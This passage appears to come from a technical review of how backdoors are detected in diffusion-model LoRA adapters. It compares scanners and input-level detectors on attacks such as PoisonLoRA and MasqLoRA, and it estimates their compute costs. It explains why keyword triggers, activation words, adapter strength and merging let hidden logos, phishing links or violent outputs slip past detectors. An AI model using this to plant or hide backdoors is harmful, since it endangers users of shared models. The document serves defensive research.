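The site would therefore need a second test before removing anything. Suppose the site wants at least 90% of the adapters it removes to be backdoored, and the second test confirms every real backdoor. The test could wrongly confirm at most about one in every 100 clean adapters that reach it. The site would then remove about ten backdoored adapters and one clean one.

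TokenScanner's candidate tokens make such a test possible. Taking the top five tokens for each of the 118 flagged adapters gives 590 candidates. The site could add each candidate to several ordinary prompts, generate images with and without the adapter, and look for unexpected changes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* recommends the same kind of comparison for language models.

If "sportswear" adds the same logo to every picture, or a password-like string produces violent images, the adapter clearly does something that isn't described on its page. Activation words are harder to judge. "Sks" was a trigger in Liu and Zhang's tests, but people also use it as an activation word in harmless adapters. If it makes an adapter draw an unfamiliar person, the token alone doesn't show whether the uploader hid that person or just forgot to describe them.

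These figures depend heavily on the true share of backdoored adapters, which is unknown. If only one of 1,000 scanned adapters had a backdoor, the scan would still raise about 109 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flagged adapters would be backdoored.

### Triggers that have not had a model-level test

The seven attack settings did not include sentence patterns or triggers defined by meaning.

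When the trigger is a sentence pattern, the scan has no obvious token to find. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* includes a pattern that matches "The man with a rifle hunts in forest". The nouns and verbs can vary, so training would spread the response over many words instead of concentrating it on a few. Common words such as "the" and "with" might score higher, but they also appear in ordinary captions.

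The triggers in SemBD, by Chen and colleagues (a different team from PoisonLoRA's), raise a similar problem. Such an adapter might respond more strongly than usual to "dog", "ball" and "beach", but none of these words would set off the backdoor alone, because it needs the whole combination. Liu and Zhang did test a prompt-level version of TokenScanner on SemBD, but they started from prompts that already contained the full trigger.

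A defender could extend the scan from single tokens to whole sentences. The calculation would be the same, since ΔW acts on any text vector, and SCOPE already scores complete prompts this way. Choosing the sentences would be difficult because, unlike tokens, they don't come from a fixed list.

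## Why a small adapter is harder to judge

A scan of an adapter produces a short list of words that the adapter responds to strongly. If a whole model draws the same unexpected picture whenever a prompt contains a certain word, that is good evidence of a backdoor, but with an adapter the word may simply be its activation word.

### One word, one character

Suppose someone downloads an adapter for a cartoon fox named Zorvik. The fox wasn't in the base model's training data, so the base model draws something different each time the name appears in a prompt. The adapter works only if the name produces the same fox in every picture.

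Many detectors treat this as suspicious. UFID flags a prompt if its images stay similar when other words change, and TokenScanner flags an adapter if a few tokens score much higher than the rest. The fox's name could set off either detector. SCOPE, the search by Qiu and colleagues, uses much the same signs to find an adapter's intended subject.

A style adapter causes a different problem. An adapter that imitates oil paintings may put brush strokes in every picture, so its pictures will differ from the base model's for every word tested. The table gives invented distances between an adapter's images and the base model's.

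| Word in the prompt | Character adapter | Style adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Activation word | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Hidden trigger that adds a logo | 0.20 | 0.38 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.15 would flag two words in the character adapter, one of them harmless, and every word in the style adapter. At a threshold of 0.40, it would flag only the two activation words.

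The defender has to test prompts that include the activation word, because some triggers depend on it. MasqLoRA's triggers, for example, add "cool" to the activation word "car" or "high-quality" to the name of a style. A defender who left out the activation word would miss both backdoors.

### A search that rewards consistent images

Chen and colleagues, who designed PoisonLoRA, ran into this problem when they tried to find its triggers. They considered several existing defences but tested only PEFTGuard, the classifier trained on adapter weights. They ruled out T2IShield as suitable only for "pixel-level diffusion". This is wrong, because T2IShield reads the attention maps of words in Stable Diffusion. They also built their own search, based on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues.

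The search starts with 20 prompts of up to three tokens. The words come from a list of common nouns and adjectives and from tags stored in the adapter's file. The base model and the adapter each generate ten images per prompt, and the search calculates

score = tanh(−1.5 × variety with the adapter + 1.0 × (1 − similarity between the two models' images) + 1.3 × variety in the base model)

The tanh function only maps the result to between −1 and 1. A prompt scores well if the adapter's images are all alike, the base model's images vary, and the two sets differ. The search keeps the best prompts, changes or combines their words, and repeats this for 200 rounds.

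A clean activation word fits that description perfectly, as these invented numbers show:

| Word | Variety with the adapter | Similarity between models | Variety in the base model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Hidden trigger | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| "Zorvik" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues ran the search on two poisoned versions of "Artem", an adapter that imitates a fantasy landscape artist. One added a Nike logo when the prompt contained "sportswear", and the other added a phishing link when the prompt contained "sexy".

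Neither search found its trigger, although both trigger words were in the search vocabulary. The logo adapter's best prompt, "stupid, issue, spare", scored 0.898 and produced people in casual street clothes, which the team interpreted as a leak of the sportswear backdoor. That is weak evidence, because people in generated pictures often wear casual clothes. The result for the other adapter was more convincing. Its best prompt, "recovery, beating, statistics", scored 0.904, and one image contained a block of broken text that looked like part of a web address.

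The high scores are weak evidence by themselves because Chen and colleagues give no results for the clean Artem adapter, which might have scored just as well. They also noticed that the images had Artem's style even though the prompts didn't include the adapter's activation word, and concluded that the adapter's ordinary function makes its hidden one harder to recover.

### Testing a candidate word

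Once a scan or search has identified a candidate word, the defender still has to find out what that word does. The test below combines parts from several papers, none of which describes the whole procedure or measures its error rate.

The defender generates images from several ordinary prompts under four conditions: with and without the candidate word, and with and without the adapter. All four use the same seeds, so the starting noise can't cause the differences. The defender then picks something that appears in the images, such as a logo, and counts how often it appears:

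effect = (adapter with word − adapter without word) − (base model with word − base model without word)

Qiu and colleagues compare images with and without the adapter. The semantic probing by Lyu and colleagues compares phrases with and without the trigger word in both models, though not through images. *LoRango* (2026) describes adapters whose hidden behaviour appears only when a matching pair is loaded. It uses a four-way comparison with the same prompt and seed to isolate what the two adapters do together.

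| Share of images | Fox, word "Zorvik" | Zebra, word "zebra" | Nike logo, word "sportswear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without the word | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base model with the word | 0% | 98% | 14% |
| Adapter without the word | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapter with the word | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Effect, in percentage points | 93 | −1 | 80 |

Chen and colleagues reported the 14% for the DreamShaper base model and the 94% for a poisoned Artem adapter. The other numbers are invented. The test should include the base model because even a clean model sometimes draws a Nike logo on sportswear, as the 14% shows, so one logo doesn't prove that an adapter has a backdoor.

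The calculation also handles style adapters. If brush strokes appear in every image from the adapter, with or without the word, they contribute nothing to the result.

But the fox and the logo both have large effects, so the defender still has to compare them with what the adapter's page advertises. If the page offers a cartoon fox, that explains the fox but not the logo.

This comparison is easy only if the page is complete, and some uploaders may not mention that their adapter draws a real person. Qiu and colleagues cite a study that flagged 33,804 of 221,304 model files on Civitai, about 15%, as targeting real individuals. Such an adapter may break a site's rules without having a backdoor. If the defender can guess who the person is, they can check the guess with PAIA, a method by Yuan and colleagues.

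Side effects of training can also show up in the test. If most of the fox pictures show autumn woods, the word "forest" may start to produce orange trees. A logo might have an innocent cause too, such as training pictures that happened to show one brand of clothing. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could excuse a planted logo as a random artifact. The test can show that a word produces a logo, but not whether someone intended it.

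The choice of prompts matters as well. Chen and colleagues measured how often PoisonLoRA's triggers worked with and without the adapter's own activation word:

| Adapter and hidden behaviour | With activation word | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Artem, common word adds a phishing link | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| Clyde, common word adds a phishing link | 90.0% | 50.4% |
| Line, secret key produces sexual images | 47.8% | 84.8% |
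| Line, secret key produces bloody images | 28.4% | 98.0% |

Clyde imitates a fantasy illustrator, and Line produces manga line drawings. The activation word helped the first two triggers and interfered with the other two, so a defender should test each candidate with and without it. Even if a defender guessed the poisoned Artem adapter's trigger correctly, ten images generated without the activation word would have about a 32% chance of showing no link.

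### Detectors that already know the trigger

Input-level detectors only have to judge one prompt, but they may still face this difficulty. Liu and Zhang tested two of them on 840 backdoored adapters. NaviT2I masks one word at a time, and GrainPS checks whether object words keep their meaning. They gave both detectors the true trigger, which TokenScanner did not have.

| Adapters flagged | NaviT2I | GrainPS | TokenScanner |
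|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object version | 96.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| MasqLoRA, style version | 100% | 85.8% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, common keyword | 1.7% | 3.3% | 95.8% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret key | 41.7% | 28.3% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 90.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Rickrolling, attribute version | 91.7% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | 90.0% | 84.2% | 100% |
| Clean adapters | 26.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

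Of the 120 adapters with PoisonLoRA's keyword backdoor, NaviT2I flagged only two and GrainPS flagged four. NaviT2I also flagged 219 of the 840 clean adapters, so it was almost 16 times as likely to flag a clean adapter as one with this backdoor.

Both detectors probably perform poorly because the adapter adds to what the word produces without changing the word's meaning. "Sportswear" still produces sportswear, only with a logo on it, so GrainPS has little to detect. Masking the word removes the clothes along with the logo, but NaviT2I allows for a large change when the masked word is important. NaviT2I also identified the trigger word for only 6.7% of the keyword adapters, and GrainPS for only 7.5%.

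Liu and Zhang also made an input-level version of TokenScanner and compared it with five other detectors in fifteen attack settings. They ran each backdoored model or adapter on 500 clean prompts and 500 prompts with the trigger. Four settings used MasqLoRA or PoisonLoRA, and most of the other eleven used whole models. Two of the eleven used VillanDiffusion, which may belong with the adapters because Liu and Zhang treated it as an adapter in their first test. The averages below are given both with VillanDiffusion counted as an adapter and without.

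| Triggered prompts caught | MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA | Other eleven settings | Adapters including VillanDiffusion | Other nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 50% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| SET | 24% | 62% | 46% | 57% |
| GrainPS | 42% | 35% | 47% | 30% |
| DAA-S | 6% | 23% | 4% | 27% |
| TokenScanner, input-level version | 86% | 99% | 90% | 100% |

NaviT2I and SET, which rescales the attention scores and measures how the model reacts, did much worse on the two attacks designed for adapters than on whole-model attacks. Counting VillanDiffusion as an adapter attack removes most of that gap, and GrainPS did better on adapters with either grouping. Each group's average also combines very different results. NaviT2I caught 94.6% of triggered prompts for MasqLoRA's style version but only 4.2% for PoisonLoRA's keywords. Among the whole-model attacks, it caught 100% for the personalization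 attack and 27.6% for SemBD.

Rickrolling allows a closer comparison, because Liu and Zhang tested it both as an adapter and as a whole model. NaviT2I caught 90.0% and 91.7% of the two versions as adapters, and 100% and 97.8% as whole models. GrainPS did better on the adapters, catching 84.2% and 63.3%, than on the whole models, where it caught 58.2% and 45.2%. The two tests set their thresholds differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little reason to think that putting a backdoor in a small file makes it much harder to detect, and the trigger and target seem to matter more.

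All these figures come from one team testing its own method against other people's. NaviT2I and GrainPS weren't designed to judge adapters, so Liu and Zhang had to adapt them for the first test. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. GrainPS caught 94.2% of MasqLoRA's object adapters in the first test, but only 12.4% of the triggered prompts for the same attack in the second. NaviT2I's detection rate fell from 96.7% to 52.4%. An independent test could easily produce a different ranking.

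### How an activation word raises the threshold

Activation words may have caused part of this drop, because they affected TokenScanner's input-level version. It detected all triggered prompts for both PoisonLoRA settings, but only 69.0% for MasqLoRA's object version and 75.6% for its style version.

This version scores each prompt by its highest-scoring token. Liu and Zhang scored 1,000 clean prompts and flagged any prompt that scored above the 95th percentile of those scores. For adapters, they added the activation word to the clean prompts, as an ordinary user would.

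Suppose ordinary words score about 2, the activation word "car" scores between 7 and 9, and the trigger word "cool" scores between 8 and 12, depending on the rest of the prompt. If the clean prompts don't include "car", the threshold might be 3, and the scanner would catch "cool" every time. Including "car" raises the threshold to almost 9, so the scanner misses any prompt in which "cool" scores 8.5.

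The scores still separated the two kinds of prompt well, with AUCs of 94.8% and 96.4%, so a lower threshold would catch more triggers. But it would also block more harmless requests for pictures of cars. Leaving the activation word out of the clean prompts would make the results look better, but the scanner would raise false alarms on the word that people download the adapter to use.

### Strength, base model and sampler

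An adapter's behaviour depends partly on the strength the user chooses, the base model, and any other adapters in use, whereas a whole model comes with most of its settings fixed. A defender may therefore test a backdoored adapter under conditions in which the backdoor doesn't work.

Strength has the clearest effect. Chen and colleagues tested the Line adapter with a backdoor that adds a phishing link:

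| Strength | Link appears with the trigger | Link appears without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 16% |
| 1.3 | 92% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 66% |

Someone testing this adapter at a strength of 0.7 would see nothing wrong, even with the right trigger, but at 1.5 they would see the link in two-thirds of the pictures without knowing the trigger.

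Turning up the strength might therefore be a useful extra check, although nobody has tested it as a detector and it wouldn't work for every backdoor. Without the trigger, the same kind of link never appeared in more than 14% of the Artem adapter's images, and logos never appeared in more than 10% of images from any adapter tested. The secret keys for bloody images stayed almost completely hidden at every strength.

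Setting an adapter's strength too high can also stop a backdoor from working. Artem's key for bloody images worked every time at a strength of 1.0 but only 6% of the time at 1.5. A defender should therefore test the recommended strength and also higher and lower ones.

TokenScanner's denoiser ratio doesn't have this problem, because changing the strength multiplies every token's score by the same factor. But the ratio can't show whether a suspicious word has a visible effect at the strength people use.

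Changing the base model made less difference. Chen and colleagues trained their poisoned adapters on DreamShaper, then used them with three other base models on Civitai and four on LibLib. The triggers worked 83% to 100% of the time. All of these base models could load the same adapters, so the results don't cover generators with a different design.

The base model had more effect on how often the logo appeared without its trigger. On Civitai, this happened in 7% of images from DreamShaper and in none from the other three models. A tester using one of those three would not have seen the logo by accident.

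The logo trigger always worked across five samplers on Civitai, but the sampler affected how often the logo appeared without the trigger, from 8% to 24% of images. A defender hoping to notice a backdoor by accident should therefore try more than one sampler.

### Adapters in combination

People also merge several adapters into a new file. Chen and colleagues merged Bichu, a poisoned oil-painting adapter, with Mix4, a clean one that draws anime-style girls. The trigger was again a common word that adds a phishing link.

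| Strength of Bichu to Mix4 | Trigger alone | Trigger with Bichu's activation word | Trigger with Mix4's activation word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% | 87.6% |
| 1 to 1 | 76.0% | 97.6% | 74.0% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 29.4% | 75.2% | 21.8% |

A stronger clean adapter weakened the backdoor, but the poisoned adapter's activation word restored much of it. Someone inspecting a merged file may not know that word, because the file's page may not list every adapter that went into it. A tester who knew only Mix4's activation word would see the last backdoor in about one image in five.

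Merging doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with five clean adapters, one after another. Both the logo and the phishing link still appeared in all 100 test images after the fifth merge. Each merge used equal proportions, so the results don't show what would happen if the clean adapters were given much more weight.

Lyu and colleagues stacked up to four of their backdoored adapters instead:

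| Number of MasqLoRA adapters | Object trigger works | Style trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 77.2% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 68.7% |
| 4 | 91.6% | 65.5% |

Ordinary images also matched their prompts less well as the number of adapters grew, especially with style adapters. The style trigger may therefore have weakened partly because the adapters interfered with one another's normal function.

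Merging could make a scan of the weights harder too. If a merged file contains ten adapters, their activation words may all score high and push a hidden trigger out of the top five tokens. Liu and Zhang report no tests on merged files. A sharing site could avoid this problem by scanning adapters before anyone merges them, but not when the original files came from somewhere else.

Scanning every original file wouldn't be enough for adapters like those in *LoRango*, because neither file shows the hidden behaviour on its own and no trigger word sets it off. Someone who plans to use several adapters together also has to test that combination.

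## What each kind of check costs

The compute needed to test an adapter, alone or combined with others, depends mainly on how many times the test runs the denoiser. Generating one image usually takes 25 to 50 denoising steps. Some detectors need several finished images, while others stop after a few steps. Scanning the weights requires only matrix products.

### Counting denoising steps

Zhai and colleagues timed three input-level detectors on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, with 50 steps per image. T2IShield ran 50 steps in 7.4 seconds, UFID ran 200 in 33.0 seconds and NaviT2I ran about seven in 1.2 seconds. Each detector took 0.15 to 0.18 seconds per step, so the number of steps is a good guide to running time on any hardware.

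NaviT2I runs one step for the full prompt and one for each word it masks. An average caption has about six such words, so it takes about seven steps. SET runs the first five steps normally, then repeats them for each of its five scaling factors, for a total of 30.

| Check | One decision covers | Work for one decision | Time | Same test as NaviT2I's 1.2 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureDiffusion, extended version | One model, noise triggers only | About 13,250 steps on batches of tiny images, plus gradients | 40 s on an RTX 4090 | No |
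| UFID | One prompt | 4 or 5 images | 33.0 s on an RTX 3090, or 24.0 s on two | Only the 33.0 s |
| BlackMirror | One prompt | 6 images, plus questions to a vision-language model | 25.5 s on two RTX 3090s | No |
| T2IShield | One prompt | 1 image | 7.4 s on an RTX 3090 | Yes |
| SET | One prompt | 30 steps | No published time; about 5 s at the RTX 3090's rate | Estimate |
| NaviT2I | One prompt | About 7 steps | 1.2 s on an RTX 3090 | Yes |
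| PAIA | One known concept in one adapter | Noise predictions, no images | About 54 s | No |
| TokenScanner, input-level version | One prompt | Matrix products | 0.00093 s on an RTX 4090 | No |
| TokenScanner | One adapter | About 6.3 million matrix products | 0.4 s, or 3.4 s with the text encoder; hardware not named | No |

PureDiffusion takes only 40 seconds because the test models draw images of 32 by 32 pixels. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* uses 530 rounds of optimisation, averaging 25 steps each. On Stable Diffusion, that many steps would take more than half an hour on an RTX 3090, even for a single image and without computing gradients.

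The extra steps improve detection. On triggers the researchers chose to be hard to reconstruct, PureDiffusion classified 83% to 99% of models correctly, depending on the attack. Elijah, which uses only the first denoising step, classified 28% to 38% correctly.

The two times for UFID come from different papers. Only the 24.0 seconds that Li and colleagues measured is comparable with BlackMirror's 25.5 seconds, because they ran both detectors on the same two cards. Both detectors spend most of their time generating images. Li and colleagues argue that UFID's comparisons between images are slow because the number of pairs grows quickly, but five images make only ten pairs, and comparing two lists of numbers takes almost no time next to generating an image.

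*UFID* reports that its method only slightly increases the time Stable Diffusion takes, and attributes this to modern samplers that need about 25 steps. Fewer steps can't explain the small increase, because they shorten ordinary image generation by the same proportion. A more likely reason is that the experiments ran on A100 data-centre cards with 80 GB of memory, which can generate several images in parallel. On the RTX 3090, UFID took more than four times as long as generating a single image.

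### Savings that make detection worse

BlackMirror could save time by drawing fewer images in its second stage. Li and colleagues tried this with one backdoor of each type:

| Images in the second stage | False alarms, object swap | False alarms, fixed picture | False alarms, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 18% | 34% | 16% |
| 5 | 14% | 28% | 16% |

Three images worked as well as five for the patch but not for the other two targets, so someone who doesn't know the target would need all five.

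SET leaves even less room to reduce compute. When Li and colleagues, a different team, used three denoising steps instead of five, SET's average AUC fell from 95% to 42%. With seven steps it was 68%, so a defender can't assume that more compute will make a detector more accurate.

### What gets cheaper with an adapter

An adapter takes much less time to download and much less space to store than a full model. Yuan and colleagues report sizes of about 25 MB for a rank-32 adapter and 5 GB for the full Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a thousand adapters take up about as much space as five full models.

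Applying the weight change also takes less computation, because A and B are thin. For the largest key matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a rank-8 adapter needs about a sixtieth as many multiplications per token as a full-size change.

TokenScanner puts each of the 49,408 tokens into four templates, which gives 197,632 text vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, each with a key change and a value change, so each vector needs 32 products, or about 6.3 million in total.

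The text vectors come from the base model, so a defender can calculate them once and reuse them for every adapter that uses the base model's text encoder. Liu and Zhang's times exclude this calculation and loading the model, so the first scan takes longer than 0.4 seconds. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, the scanner has to run the altered encoder on all 197,632 short prompts, which probably accounts for most of the extra three seconds.

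TokenScanner also needs scores from 200 clean reference adapters. Scanning them takes about 11 minutes at 3.4 seconds each, and the defender can reuse the scores.

A defender can also store the base model's images and reuse them to test every adapter on that model, as long as every test uses the same prompts, seeds and settings.

UFID, BlackMirror, NaviT2I and SET take about as much compute per prompt for an adapter as for a full checkpoint, because each denoising step runs the whole base model whether the adapter file is 2 MB or 200 MB.

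Some set-up work must also be repeated for each adapter. SET must learn how the suspect model responds to 1,000 clean prompts, which takes 30,000 denoising steps, or about 75 minutes on an RTX 3090. The input-level version of TokenScanner also needs 1,000 clean prompts for each suspect model, but scoring them takes about one second.

### Trying every word with images

The most direct way to look for a one-token trigger is to generate images for the whole vocabulary. With four images per token, the defender needs

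49,408 × 4 = 197,632 images

Searching one adapter takes about 110 hours, or four and a half days, if each image takes two seconds. That is fairly optimistic, because an image took 7.4 seconds on the RTX 3090, and at that speed the search would take 17 days. Comparing the adapter with the base model requires another 197,632 images, but the defender can reuse them for later adapters.

This budget covers one template at one strength. Four templates would take 18 days, and testing each at three strengths would take 55. One template might be enough, since TokenScanner caught 95.0% of backdoored adapters with one and 96.55% with four. Without any template, it caught only 58.6%.

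Four images per token are also too few to reliably detect a trigger that often fails. Even when testing the right token, a search would have a 63% chance of missing the PoisonLoRA trigger that worked only 10.8% of the time.

Searching for two-token triggers this way is hopeless. Four images for each of the 2.4 billion ordered pairs would take about 620 years.

TokenScanner also examines 197,632 cases, because it uses four templates where the image search uses four pictures. It finishes in at most 3.4 seconds, more than 100,000 times faster than the 110-hour image search, but returns scores instead of pictures.

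### Scanning first and drawing images later

Scanning the adapter and generating images only for its top five tokens takes less compute. In Liu and Zhang's tests, those five tokens nearly always included part of the trigger.

Suppose the defender uses five ordinary prompts with four seeds each, which gives 20 images per set. The four-way comparison described earlier needs six sets, one for each candidate and one without any, both with and without the adapter:

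6 × 20 × 2 = 240 images

At two seconds per image, this takes eight minutes, and the scan adds a few seconds. The whole procedure is about 800 times faster than trying every token, even though each candidate gets 20 images instead of four. The chance of missing the trigger that fires in 10.8% of images is about 10% with 20 images, compared with 63% with four.

Testing only the top token would need 80 images and take less than three minutes. But the top token alone missed the trigger in about one in ten backdoored adapters, so testing more tokens seems worth the extra five minutes.

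For a site with 1,000 new adapters, the scans would take less than an hour. If they flagged 118 adapters, as in the earlier example with ten real backdoors, the image tests on those would take about 16 hours. Running the image tests on all 1,000 would take 133 hours.

### How extra settings multiply the cost

The eight-minute test covers only one base model and one strength. Extra strengths require new images only with the adapter, because the base model's own images don't depend on the adapter's strength. Extra base models require new images of both kinds. For b base models and s strengths, the test needs

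120 × b × (s + 1) images

| Settings | Images | Time at 2 s per image |
|---|---|---|
| One base model, one strength | 240 | 8 minutes |
| One base model, three strengths | 480 | 16 minutes |
| Four base models, three strengths | 1,920 | 64 minutes |
| The same, with and without the activation word | 3,840 | 2 hours 8 minutes |

The scan adds almost nothing to these totals. The defender doesn't have to repeat the denoiser scan for each strength, and a base model with a different text encoder requires only another short scan.

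Testing pairs of adapters takes much longer, because n adapters make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. At eight minutes a pair, someone who uses three adapters together can test all three pairs in 24 minutes. A collection of 20 adapters has 190 pairs, which would take about 25 hours. A site with 1,000 adapters has 499,500 pairs, which would take more than seven years on one card.

The test can be smaller for adapters like those in *LoRango*, whose hidden behaviour needs no trigger word. The defender can reuse the images from each adapter alone and generate only 20 new ones per pair. Testing every pair among the 1,000 adapters would still take about 231 days, assuming 20 ordinary prompts at one strength are enough to reveal the behaviour. A site can't realistically do this, but a user can test the few adapters they combine.

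### Paying once or for every prompt

An adapter needs to be checked only once unless someone changes the file, while an input-level detector has to run every time a user enters a prompt.

At 50 steps per image, the 240-image test uses 12,000 denoising steps. The same number of steps would check about 1,700 prompts with NaviT2I or 60 with UFID. A hobbyist who makes a few hundred pictures with an adapter would therefore use less computation by running NaviT2I on every prompt than by running the image test. A busy service handles so many prompts that the image test would take almost no computation in comparison.

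The main table overstates how much time some detectors add to a running service. T2IShield reads the model's attention maps while the model generates the image, which the service has to do anyway if the prompt is clean. It therefore adds almost no time to clean prompts, although Zhai and colleagues count the full 7.4 seconds as detection time. NaviT2I adds about a second to clean prompts but can stop a suspicious one before the model generates anything.

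Generating images for 1,000 clean prompts takes about two hours on an RTX 3090. NaviT2I would add roughly 20 minutes, UFID about seven hours, and TokenScanner's input-level version about one second.

Using an input-level detector to judge a whole model can take as much compute as the exhaustive search. BlackMirror would take about 106 hours on two RTX 3090s to check the 15,000 prompts from the earlier "sportswear" example.
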